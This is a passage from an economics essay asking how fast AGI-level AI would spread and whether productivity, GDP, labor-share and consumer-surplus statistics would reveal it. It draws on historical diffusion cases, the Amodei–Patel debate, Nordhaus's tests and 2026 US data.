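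The speed of physical investment is just as uncertain. Korinek and colleagues assume that for every 1% rise in what capital earns, the capital stock rises by 3%. They admit that five years of saving at historical rates would not provide that much capital, but argue that AI needs mostly computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

In the extreme scenario, this assumption makes the capital stock in 2030 about 56% larger than it would have been without AI. Capital in the model is normally worth about three and a half years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth nearly two years of GDP. Building it in the three and a half years available would take extra investment of more than half of GDP every year, on top of the quarter or so that the economy invests without AI. Foreign savings could fund some of it. If the capital stock did not respond at all, the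 same AI, used just as widely, would raise output by about 13%, roughly the gain in TFP, instead of 32%.

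## How long new technology takes to spread

Growth models can estimate how much an AGI-level system might add to output, but people still have to put it to work. If that takes decades, the absence of a visible economic effect is weak evidence that no such system has been deployed. *AGI is not a milestone* predicts that it will take decades, based on the precedent of electricity and computing, while Amodei expects it to take a few years. Electric motors and computers did spread slowly, so the disagreement is about whether what delayed them would also delay AI.

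### Electric motors in factories

American factories probably began to drive machines with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison started selling electric power. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, the economic historian Paul David (2000) estimates that electric motors supplied under 0.5% of manufacturing's mechanical power at the end of the 1880s, about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. Their share passed one half only around 1920. Homes were no quicker to adopt electricity, and David (1990) found that just 3% of American residences had electric light in 1899.

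Productivity began to surge later still, about 36 years after the first factory motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) calculates that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups.

Much of the delay came from the way people built factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam engine turned long metal shafts beneath the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. The shafts turned all day however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a motor but kept the shafts, which usually saved no money in a large plant. Later, owners divided the machines into groups, each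 with its own motor and short shaft. Giving every machine its own motor became common only after that. Machines could then stand wherever the work required. This mattered more than the saving in energy, because owners could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of production.

David and Wright attribute much of the slow start to factory owners already having working steam plants, which gave them little reason to rebuild. Power from the grid also stayed expensive until about 1914 to 1917. Then war and new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages rose to 50–70% above their level a decade earlier. Higher wages and good conditions for investment gave owners a reason to build the new kind of factory. Part of the 36-year delay therefore had causes unrelated to the motors themselves.

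The surge was smaller outside manufacturing. In the estimates that David and Wright use, total factor productivity (TFP) rose by 76% in manufacturing during the 1920s but by 22% in the private economy as a whole, or about 2% a year.

### Computers and Solow's remark

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American labor productivity had grown by roughly 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, half its earlier pace, and growth stayed slow for several more years before speeding up. Murray (2017), in *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?*, gives 3.2% a year for 1995–2004 and 1.3% for 2004–2015. Nine years at 3.2% instead of 1.5% leave output per hour about 16% higher. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, attribute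 the 1995–2004 surge mainly to America's role in the global information technology industry. In a report prepared during 1995, the White House's economic advisers had projected productivity growth of only 1.2% a year until the end of 2002.

Computers may have been too small a part of the economy to matter much when Solow wrote. Triplett considers this explanation, among others, in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1999). David cites an estimate that supports it: hardware and software together added about 0.26 percentage points a year to output growth between 1987 and 1993.

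David also thinks that firms adopted personal computers without changing much about how they worked. Factory owners had done much the same when they attached a motor to the old shafts. Firms replaced single-purpose machines, such as dedicated word processors, with general-purpose computers that often served as terminals for the old mainframe. Staff produced better-looking reports and spent a good deal of time learning new software, which its makers kept changing.

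David's figures give only weak support to the idea that each new technology spreads faster than the last. Electric motors took 25 years to go from 0.5% to 38% of factory power. Computers took 18 years to make the same climb as a share of the services that firms get from their equipment. But only the computer figures count improvements in quality. David finds almost the same pace for both when he uses a fairer measure, based on the motors that drove individual tools and machines.

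The length of the delay also depends on when one starts counting. The surge of 1995 came 24 years after the first microprocessor but about forty years after companies began using mainframes. For AGI-level AI, the count should start when the system is deployed, and by then firms will have had years of practice with weaker models. They will already have accounts, contracts and security approvals, and can use the better model through the same connection. So the delay between AGI-level AI and its effects could be much shorter than the delay between the first chatbots and theirs.

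### Amodei's two exponentials

In his interview with Patel, Amodei said that AI would spread through the economy faster than any earlier technology, though still with limits. This spread is the second of his two exponentials. His main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, which a single developer can set up very easily.

In a large company, the legal, security and compliance departments have to approve the tool, and someone has to provide it to every employee who needs it. Executives who do not follow AI must decide that spending $50 million on it makes sense, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. An old program that checks code before release may need rewriting. Amodei said the model can rewrite it, but somebody has to tell it to. Start-ups therefore adopt a new product many months before a large company that sells food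 does, even though some big firms now take shortcuts in procurement to get it sooner.

These delays last months, which is consistent with Amodei's estimate that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow the "country of geniuses" within one or two years, or five at most. In his slow case, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, when the industry's revenue is in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030. He would add another year or two for robotics.

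Amodei's uncertainty affects how much computing power Anthropic buys. The company must order it a year or two ahead. If it committed to $1 trillion of computing a year from the end of 2027 and its revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. So he orders less than his forecasts of capability alone would justify. This caution is consistent with believing in genius-level AI but not in its prompt adoption, and also with having doubts about genius-level AI itself. Patel told him that his views seemed compatible with trillions of dollars of value being ten years away.

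AI's effect on GDP might also trail AI sales by a few years. Factory owners paid for electric motors for a generation before productivity surged, and firms could likewise spend heavily on AI while still learning how to use it. But they would be unlikely to keep paying trillions for years without getting something in return.

The technology could also spread very unevenly. Amodei worries that Silicon Valley and places with social ties to it could grow 50% a year while growth elsewhere stays not much above its usual rate. If the fast-growing places produced 2% of a country's output, they would add only one percentage point to national growth.

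### Is diffusion an excuse?

Patel dismisses talk of diffusion as "cope" and argues that a capable AI should be easier to bring into a firm than a human. An AI can read all of a company's messages and shared files in minutes, and its copies can share what they know. Hiring a person is risky because the candidates who most want the job may not be the best ones, but a firm that has vetted one copy of a model can take on as many identical copies as it likes. Despite the trouble, firms hire humans all the time and pay them, by his figure, more than $50 trillion a year, because humans are useful. Patel infers that if firms are slow to take on AI, the AI must lack something that humans have.

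He thinks it can't learn on the job. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. For years he has tried to build tools from language models for tasks whose input and output are text, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. The models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, but he can't coach them to improve as he would an employee, so he still hires people for this work.

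Amodei replied that big companies adopt Claude Code later than start-ups do, although both get the same product. The comparison is useful because a missing ability in the model can't easily explain the difference. But it accounts for a lag of only months, and part of that lag may still reflect capability, since a model could do worse on a bank's complicated old software than on a start-up's new code.

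Amodei said that programmers rarely complain that Claude is new to the company, because it can read the company's code. Patel answered that code is unusual because it provides a written record of what a newcomer has to know, which few other jobs have. Amodei thought that models might manage anyway, since they can take in about a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. He also saw a good chance that Anthropic or others would solve lasting, on-the-job learning within a year or two. But he conceded that models could not yet operate a computer screen reliably enough, and he called this one of the things "actually blocking deployment". By his account, missing capability therefore explained some of the slow uptake in February 2026.

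The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Patel by imagining that every laboratory stopped making new frontier models today. He thinks that people, given ten years to adapt to the systems of early 2026, would still automate most of the tasks in today's white-collar digital jobs. If missing capability were the whole explanation, use of AI would soon level off instead.

That is a plausible guess, and the way use of earlier inventions grew supports it. But people would spend those ten years writing down what their staff know, building tools to catch the model's mistakes, and splitting jobs into pieces it can handle. Much of this work makes up for things the model can't do, and an AGI-level system would need far less of it. The thought experiment therefore shows that weaker AI spreads slowly, but not that AGI would.

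Patel's comparison with hiring also has a weakness. Employers already have contracts, managers, payrolls and desks for human recruits, and much of their hiring replaces people who have left. They have much less practice at finding useful work for a thousand extra staff at once. Still, an AI that could do a skilled person's job could fill many existing positions, with an email account and a manager. The closer a system comes to AGI, the harder it is to blame slow uptake on customers. If Patel is right about this, an economy with no visible change is fairly strong evidence that nobody is selling such a system.

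### Delays that AI could shorten

Engineers needed decades to work out how to design a factory with a motor on every machine. An AGI-level system could study a firm's records, propose a better way to organise the work, rewrite the old software and teach the staff. Of the delays that slowed earlier technologies, the time spent learning how to use them would probably shrink most, provided that managers let the system do this work.

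Sunk costs slowed the switch from steam to electricity, but they would rarely slow the switch to AI in office work. A factory owner had already paid for his steam engine and building, so keeping them was cheap, while electrifying properly meant paying for a new factory. Salaries fall due every month, so a firm that could get the same work from AI at a tenth of the cost would start saving almost at once. Notice periods, employment law and loyalty would still hold some firms back. Patel said that if established companies refused to use the geniuses, the geniuses could start companies of their own. These new companies would have no old systems to replace, though they would need licences, premises and customers.

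Electrification also had to wait for cheap power, as AI has to wait for computing capacity. Amodei estimated in February that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and roughly tripling that amount each year. If an AGI-level system arrived while chips were scarce, it might be too expensive for most firms to run. Such a system could help design chips and use them efficiently, but builders would still have to put up the data centers.

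### Delays that would remain

Some delays have little to do with intelligence. A clinical trial has to last long enough to show whether patients get better. Patel pointed out that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, so better drugs would mean fewer failed trials. Amodei agreed that trials would go faster, within limits. He said that the Covid vaccine took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio in remote places decades after a vaccine was invented. He regards polio as the extreme case and expects most of the economy to move much faster.

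People reserve decisions about regulation and liability for themselves. An AI could draft an application in a minute, but a regulator might still take a year to rule on it. Where the law requires a licensed engineer or doctor to sign off on work, the number of people who can sign limits how much gets done, and each of them has reason to be careful about what they sign. Governments could change such rules quickly, but whether they would is a political matter, and more capable AI might make them more cautious.

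Companies could come to trust AI quickly in work where mistakes show up quickly, but slowly in much of medicine, lending and construction. To be 95% confident that a system makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 cases in a row without such an error. If the work is matching invoices to orders, many copies of the AI could get through 30,000 in an afternoon, and the company could check them the same day. If the work is approving thirty-year mortgages, the lender will not know for years which decisions were bad, however fast the AI made them.

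These delays would hold up parts of the economy for years, while software, advertising and bookkeeping changed quickly. The full effect of AGI would therefore come late, but its early effects could still be visible. However, the bottlenecks described in growth theory limit how far a few fast sectors can lift the national total.

### The same gain at three speeds

Suppose that an AGI-level system will eventually raise output by 30%, close to the gain in Anthropic's extreme scenario, once every firm that is going to use it does so. Adoption typically starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, which makes an S-shaped curve. If it takes T years to go from 1% to 99% of the eventual users, the share s that has adopted after t years is

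s = 1 / (1 + e^(−9.19 × (t/T − 0.5)))

and output, compared with a world without the system, is 1 + 0.3 × s.

If T is ten years, adoption rises from 1% to 2.5% in the first year. Output goes from 1.003 to 1.007, so the system adds 0.4 percentage points to growth. In the fifth year, adoption rises from 29% to 50% and output goes from 1.086 to 1.15, which adds 5.9 points. The table shows the growth the system adds in selected years, beyond what the economy would have had without it.

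| Year | Adoption takes 3 years | Adoption takes 10 years | Adoption takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

The economy ends up 30% larger in every column. If adoption takes three years, the effect is hard to miss in the first year and unmistakable in the second. If it takes ten, the first two years could pass for ordinary variation, and the system doesn't add as much as a normal year's growth until the third. If it takes thirty, little happens for a decade, and the best years add about 2%, slightly more than the computer surge of 1995–2004 added to productivity growth. In that case, economists might argue for years about the cause.

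If an AGI-level system had started work at the beginning of 2026, it would have added less than half a percent to that year's growth on the ten-year curve and 5% on the three-year curve.

The example fixes the final gain at 30%, but in Cunningham's model the potential gain keeps growing while firms adopt the technology. The thirty-year column is a good guide only if something else, such as a shortage of physical inputs, keeps the final gain small.

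## What output, productivity and income statistics show

Official statistics would almost certainly show the effects of an AGI-level system that spread through the economy within three years. If it took ten, the early effects might be indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations. Before ChatGPT existed, economists had already listed signs to look for.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021), a Nobel laureate at Yale, asked whether progress in computing and AI would push growth past a point after which it would keep speeding up. He called this an economic singularity. In an earlier draft, Nordhaus (2017) applied six tests to American data that mostly end in 2014 or 2015.

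Nordhaus's argument depends on how easily information capital, meaning computers, software and the like, can replace labor. If the elasticity of substitution is above one, firms use more information capital as it gets cheaper, and a growing share of income goes to its owners. Information capital also helps produce more information capital, so growth accelerates. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10% more productive each year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about seventy years. Wages also rose steeply, although workers' share of total income shrank toward zero.

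| What to look for | Why it would matter | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| An elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one | Otherwise scarce labor holds output back | Ambiguous: close to one |
| Faster productivity growth | Better machines do more of the work | No: TFP grew about 1% a year in 2000–2014 |
| A rising capital share | Income moves from workers to owners of machines | Yes: up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
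| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Cheap computing capital piles up | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital as a rising share of all capital | Computing crowds out other equipment | Yes, but slowly |
| Fast productivity growth in industries that use information technology | Gains that statisticians miss in the technology itself should raise its users' output | No |

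For the two tests with positive results, he extended the trends in a straight line. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income passes 80%. At its rate of increase since 2000, the capital share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would need more than a century to dominate the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

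Nordhaus called his projection of the capital share a primitive exercise. It extends a straight line, which is an odd way to forecast something that is supposed to accelerate. One participant in the forum thread *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data and strong assumptions about how technology would change. The tests are better at detecting an acceleration that has begun than at predicting one. In 2017 they could not have shown how capable language models would be nine years later, because nobody was buying or using such models yet.

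### The Transformation Tracker

Researchers led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson have built on Nordhaus's list to make the Transformation Tracker, a set of twelve indicators for the United States. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the tracker is meant to detect an economic transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, but much faster. AGI could be deployed without causing a change that large or fast. If Tyler Cowen is right that AGI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, the tracker may never register it.

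The lab keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and information capital. It drops the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It also drops productivity gains missing from the standard accounts, since regular data on them are hard to find, but it hopes to add a measure later.

The paper drops the ratio of capital to output because it could rise or fall in an economy on its way to explosive growth. Firms might accumulate a lot of AI equipment before it produces much, which would raise the ratio. Once machines could do most of the work, each would produce more and the ratio would fall.

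The additions include output growth, energy use, electricity generation and real interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer soon. The lab also calculates a "network-adjusted private capital share", which follows the money a customer spends on a product through the whole supply chain. Suppose a company sells a circuit board for $100. It pays $30 in wages, $20 to the owners of its machines and $50 for parts. The firms that make the parts pay $10 in wages and $40 to the owners of their machines. Capital gets 40% of the value that the board maker adds ($20 of $50), but 60% over the whole chain ($60 of $100).

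If the capital share were 100%, nobody in the production chain would earn anything for working, because machines would be making the machines. This might begin in a single industry while the national capital share still looked normal, so the lab also tracks the share in electronics manufacturing and in whichever sector has the highest share. Neither measure is rising. The electronics share is flat or slightly down, and the highest sector share is below a peak from earlier this century.

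To decide whether a recent figure is unusual, the researchers fit a straight trend to each series, typically from 1997 to 2019, and estimate how far it strays from the trend and how long it stays away. They then simulate many possible paths after 2019 that fluctuate in the same way around the level of 2010. Finally they average the real data over a year and compare the result with the simulated values:

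- At or below the 20th percentile, they rate the evidence as contradictory.
- Between the 20th and the 80th, they rate it as neutral.
- From the 80th up to the 95th, it is mild evidence of transformation.
- At the 95th or above, it is strong evidence.

The choice of 2010 has a large effect on the ratings because the simulated paths stay flat from that year on, so a series that keeps rising moves steadily away from them. A share that rose by half a percentage point a year would be eight points above its 2010 level by 2026, and the researchers might well rate it strong even if nothing had changed when AI arrived. They count such trends deliberately, because they regard a persistent trend as evidence of transformation. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence of what AI has done since 2022.

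The reading of 1 July 2026 was as follows.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral (6) | Growth of output, of TFP and of labor productivity; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; highest such share in any sector; growth of primary energy consumption |
| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; information processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; growth of electricity generation |
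| Strong (2) | Capital share of income; software and research as a share of business fixed assets |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note, rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong in May. One more had reached the mild category by July. Both strong indicators continue upward trends that began before generative AI, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

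Some of the twelve indicators would be high by luck alone. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the simulations were accurate, there should be about 1.8 mild readings and 0.6 strong ones. Six indicators are at or above the 80th percentile, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the indicators were independent. But they aren't, since three of the six all largely measure the share of the country's capital that consists of computers, software and research. Without the two that follow old trends, four of the remaining ten are high, which luck alone would produce about 12% of the time.

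The high readings also come mostly from measures of what firms own and what they pay for it. The measures of what the economy produces, which matter most for judging whether AGI-level systems are at work on a large scale, are all neutral. This pattern would fit the early part of a transformation, when the equipment is in place but production has not yet changed, but it would also fit, for a while, an investment boom that ended in disappointment.

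### American figures in late 2026

The July reading came too early to include the third quarter of 2026. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms and government, rose at a strong annual rate of 3.6% that quarter, according to Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*. The actual rise over the three months was about 0.9%, which would amount to 3.6% if it continued for a year. Growth over the full year to that quarter is a much better guide to the trend, and it was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

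The Tribune (2026) reported that output rose at a rate of 3.7% in the quarter, while hours worked rose at a rate of only 0.1%. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the business cycle from 2007 to 2019. The faster growth has made output per hour about 5% higher than it would otherwise have been, but it began three years before ChatGPT was released.

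Three weeks after the productivity release, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%, compared with 2.2% in the second quarter. If the extra output came from private firms and the estimate of hours worked doesn't change, productivity growth will probably end up around 4.5% or a little higher for the quarter, and nearer to 2.3% over the year. The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) adds that the economy grew at a rate of 4.4% when measured by incomes instead of spending, so the strength does not look like an error in one set of data.

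The rapid growth may still be temporary. The chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. Growth had therefore slowed from nearly the latest rate to almost zero within half a year. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026), published on the day of the revision, noted that running estimates for the fourth quarter of 2026 already pointed to a slowdown to 2.9%.

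The more unusual figure is the labor share. Workers received 53.0% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The arithmetic behind the decline is simple. Over the year, output per hour rose by 2.1% and the purchasing power of an hour's pay by 1.0%. When pay grows 1.1% more slowly than output, a share of about 54% falls by roughly 0.6 of a percentage point. (The match is only approximate, because statisticians adjust pay for consumer prices and output for the prices that businesses charge.)

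A new record low in the labor share is weak evidence of a real decline when it differs from the last by only a few tenths of a point, because ordinary revisions can be that large. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the share for the end of 2025 at 53.8%, then the lowest ever. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported 54.1% for the following quarter and also called it the lowest ever. Both statements can be right only if the bureau had revised the earlier figure upward in the meantime.

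The long decline in labor's share of income fits the trend that Nordhaus described. If all income that doesn't go to workers counts as capital income, as in his data, capital's share is now 47%. At his rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about seventy years, around 2096. About a decade of further data has therefore hardly changed his estimate of 2100. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the labor share falls by almost 15 percentage points by 2030, mostly after 2027. At that pace, it would be clearly below the old trend within a year or two.

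### Why officials hesitate to credit AI

Some American officials think productivity picked up too early for AI to be the reason. They point instead to changes that the pandemic forced on businesses, such as mobile ordering. Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, has argued that rising productivity may hold down inflation, but he accepts that nobody yet knows when AI's economic gains will come or what form they will take. The Congressional Budget Office still expects that the economy can grow by only about 1.8% a year without adding to inflation.

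The timing of productivity growth supports this caution. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* reports that labor productivity rose by 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, and the government later lowered the 2025 figure to 2.1%. Growth slowed even though businesses had better AI in 2025 and used more of it. Annual figures are noisy, so this is only weak evidence that AI did not raise productivity, but anyone who credits AI with the good quarters has to explain why growth was faster in 2024.

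The good quarters also have other explanations. Indeed Hiring Lab sees the recent growth as a recovery from a slump after 2022, when firms had taken on many new workers and output per hour fell. Such a recovery can make growth look strong for a time without any new technology. Fewer hours can also raise productivity. Employers added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, against 2.0 million the year before, according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised*. Economists cited in the article blame trade and immigration policies for reducing the demand for workers and their supply. They say firms also held back on hiring because they were investing heavily in AI and did not know how many people they would need. If firms leave posts empty because they expect AI to fill them, AI affects employment before it does any work. Studies of young workers in exposed occupations show effects on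 employment in more detail than national totals can.

### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

GDP counts a data center as investment while it is being built, before anyone uses it. A country's GDP could therefore grow quickly because of AI even if the AI turned out to be useless. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, US business investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, and investment in software at 9.6%. Business investment as a whole grew at 12.7%, the fastest since 2020.

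These figures overstate how much the spending adds to American GDP, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. If a company buys $1 billion of imported chips, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so the purchase adds nothing. Constructing the building, wiring it and installing the chips do add to GDP, because people in the United States do that work.

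In October 2025 Mint reported Citigroup economists' estimate that yearly spending on AI equipment had risen by 0.9% of GDP a year since 2023. This is a bigger rise than at the same point in the internet boom of the 1990s. The figure includes imported equipment, which has to be subtracted to find the direct contribution to GDP growth. If half of the additional equipment was imported, that contribution would be about 0.45 percentage points a year, and if three-quarters was, a little over 0.2. These import shares are only illustrative, but they suggest that a boom of this size could account for between a tenth and a quarter of normal growth.

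Even the smaller figure may be too high, because data centers use builders, electricians and loans that could have gone into houses. Rainey reports that the boom crowded out home building, which fell at a rate of 3.3%. In the other direction, The Standard reports that richer households were doing most of the spending in late 2026 because rising share prices had made them wealthier. To the extent that hopes for AI raised those prices, AI was adding to consumption before it had produced the profits investors hoped for.

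Investment has to keep rising to contribute to growth. If companies spend $50 billion on construction one year and $60 billion the next, they add $10 billion to GDP growth. If they spend $60 billion again in the third year, they add nothing. Construction therefore stops adding to growth when spending levels off, and reduces growth when spending falls. Using AI, however, could keep adding to growth for as long as people found more work for it.

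Labor productivity does not separate gains from AI from the effect of more equipment very well, because a worker with more equipment usually produces more per hour, whatever the equipment is. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, 6% more capital per hour raises output per hour by 2% even if technology stays the same. Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves this effect out, so it would be the better sign that people are getting something new from AI. The Stanford lab found no break in TFP.

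Nathan Sheets of Citigroup similarly said in 2025 that demand for AI equipment had raised growth but the benefits of using it had yet to appear. His colleagues expected a productivity boom within a few years and estimated that AI could add 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year. Analysts at Goldman Sachs noted that productivity had picked up mainly in technology and in fields such as scientific research, engineering and consulting. They thought it was too early to attribute the whole increase to AI, though these industries have some of the best uses for it. This is close to Nordhaus's sixth test, a test for gains among the customers of information technology. The result is more encouraging than his, but technology firms also sell the equipment for the boom, so their sales would have risen anyway.

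Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did about 1.4% of the economy's task instances in mid-2026. If AI raised productivity by 35% on each of them, as in their modest scenario, their formula gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.014 × 0.30, or about 0.25%. The 123% productivity gain in their extreme scenario gives about 0.7%. Either amount, spread over the years since 2022, would be lost in the normal variation of TFP. The neutral reading is therefore what one would expect at this level of use, and it would be the same if the models could already do all cognitive work but firms were using them for only 1.4% of it.

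### How long a rise would take to stand out

Past swings in productivity give a rough idea of how long a change in the trend could go unnoticed. From the second quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, the quarterly growth rates were 4.1%, 5.2%, 1.8%, about 0.9% (inferred from growth over the year), 2.1% and 3.6%. The government revised several of these substantially after first announcing them. It cut its estimate for the last quarter of 2025 from 2.8% to 1.8%, the figure in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, and raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%.

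The six rates come from fairly calm times, and their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average, is about 1.6 percentage points. In 2020, productivity rose at a rate of 10.6% in the second quarter and 4.9% in the third, according to investingLive's *US Q3 prelim nonfarm productivity +4.9% vs +5.6% expected* (2020). Adding those two quarters raises the standard deviation to about 3 percentage points, which is best taken as a pessimistic value.

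Averaging over more quarters reduces the noise. If each quarter's noise is independent, the standard deviation of an average over n quarters is the quarterly value divided by the square root of n. Suppose the usual trend is known and a rise counts as visible when the average is two such standard deviations above it. The number of quarters needed is then

n = (2 × standard deviation / rise)²

For a rise of one percentage point with a standard deviation of 1.6, this is 3.2², or just over ten quarters.

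| Lasting rise in productivity growth | Wait if the standard deviation is 1.6 | Wait if it is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 11 quarters | 36 quarters |
| 2 points | 3 quarters | 9 quarters |
| 5 points | 1 quarter | 2 quarters |
| 10 points | 1 quarter | 1 quarter |

After these waits, the chance that the average has passed the threshold is only about half. Detecting the rise with 80% probability takes roughly twice as long. Economists also don't know the usual trend exactly. If they estimate it from the ten years before the rise, the wait to detect a rise of one percentage point goes from 11 quarters to 14 in calm times. With the higher standard deviation, the estimate from ten years of data is so imprecise that no realistic wait would be enough.

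Even if economists found a one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth, it would be hard to attribute to AGI, because growth rose by more than that during the computer surge of 1995–2004, without AGI.

A ten-point rise in productivity growth has no peacetime precedent as a trend, but it has happened in a single quarter. Growth reached 10.6% in one quarter of 2020 because employers sent low-wage workers home during the lockdowns. Those who kept working had more productive jobs, so average output per hour rose even though the economy was in deep trouble. One such quarter would therefore not be enough to show that AGI-level AI had been deployed. If growth stayed that high for two or three quarters while employment held steady, it would be very hard to find another explanation.

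The same arithmetic applies to the earlier adoption curves if hours worked don't change. With three-year adoption, the extra 5% of output in the first year would stand out within that year, using either standard deviation. It would probably also push the tracker's indicator for labor productivity into the strong category, which requires a year's average about 1.3 to 2.5 points above normal. With ten-year adoption, the gains start so small that the average would not reach that threshold until the third or fourth year. If companies had started using such a system at the start of 2026 and it spread at that pace, the effect would appear in the productivity figures in 2028 or 2029.

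## What the statistics can miss

Those waiting times assume that statisticians record gains in full, which they often can't. GDP adds up what people pay for things, so it omits free benefits. It captures better quality only if somebody has measured the improvement. It also treats most of what firms spend on retraining and reorganising as a running cost, even if the benefits last for years. AGI-level systems could therefore do more for an economy than its statistics show. Whether they could transform it unnoticed depends on how large these gaps are.

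### What chatbots are worth to their users

Suppose a tenant asks a free chatbot about her lease instead of paying a lawyer $300. She spends the money on something else, and the lawyer finds another client. GDP is unchanged, although the tenant now has both the advice and whatever the $300 bought. Economists use the term "consumer surplus" for the difference between what a product is worth to its user and what the user pays.

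GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) is an attempt to add consumer surplus to the national accounts. Researchers offer people money to give up a product for a month, vary the amount, and count how many accept. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) did this for AI chatbots in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, with representative samples of American adults. The average user wanted $98 to go without chatbots for a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Over those eight months, the number of adult users rose from 98 million to 115 million. Multiplying users by monthly value and by twelve gives an annual surplus of about $116 billion in the first survey and $172 billion in the second.

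A minority of users accounts for most of this value. Slides by Collis show that 44% of users would give up chatbots for a dollar, while 27.5% would refuse $150 and 12% would refuse $400. The area under the resulting demand curve, up to $400, is about $98, the same as the average in the first survey. Users who would refuse $150 contribute more than nine-tenths of it. The median value was $3.40 a month in the first survey and $11.40 a month ($137 a year) in the second. For comparison, Brynjolfsson (2025) gives a median of $150 a year for Wikipedia.

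The total could be too low or too high. Some heavy users might refuse far more than $400 to give up chatbots. But people often demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. Those who use chatbots at work may also be counting the extra work they get done, which GDP may already include.

If the estimate is about right, the surplus in March 2026 was a little over half a percent of American GDP. It had grown by $56 billion in eight months, an annual rate of just under 0.3% of GDP. That is more than half of the extra growth Tyler Cowen expects from AI, so it matters to anyone looking for a small effect. But the surplus would have to rise by about $1.5 trillion, or nine times its March value, to hide five percentage points of growth in a single year.

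### Better products at the same price

Statisticians measure output growth by subtracting the rise in prices from the growth in spending. If a chatbot subscription stays at $20 a month while the model becomes twice as useful, the improvement adds nothing to measured output unless statisticians treat it as a halving of the price.

AI has improved so fast that even a tiny market could cause a noticeable error in measured GDP growth. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of over 2,000% annual growth in quality-adjusted AI output means that this output multiplied by more than 21 in a year. If households spend 0.1% of GDP on AI and the statistics miss this growth completely, measured GDP growth is too low by 0.1% times the natural logarithm of 21, or about 0.3 percentage points. Some of this overlaps with the surplus that the surveys found. Sales to firms add much less to the error. If a better model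 lets an insurer handle more policies with the same staff, GDP includes the extra policies even if the statistics miss the improvement in the model.

Smartphones give an idea of how large such errors have been. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that counting improvements in smartphones would add about 0.63 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and that counting Facebook would add between 0.05 and 0.11. These products were in wide use long before ChatGPT, so the statistics were already missing gains of this kind. Unmeasured gains from AI can hide an acceleration only to the extent that they make the gap between the statistics and actual welfare grow faster than it did before.

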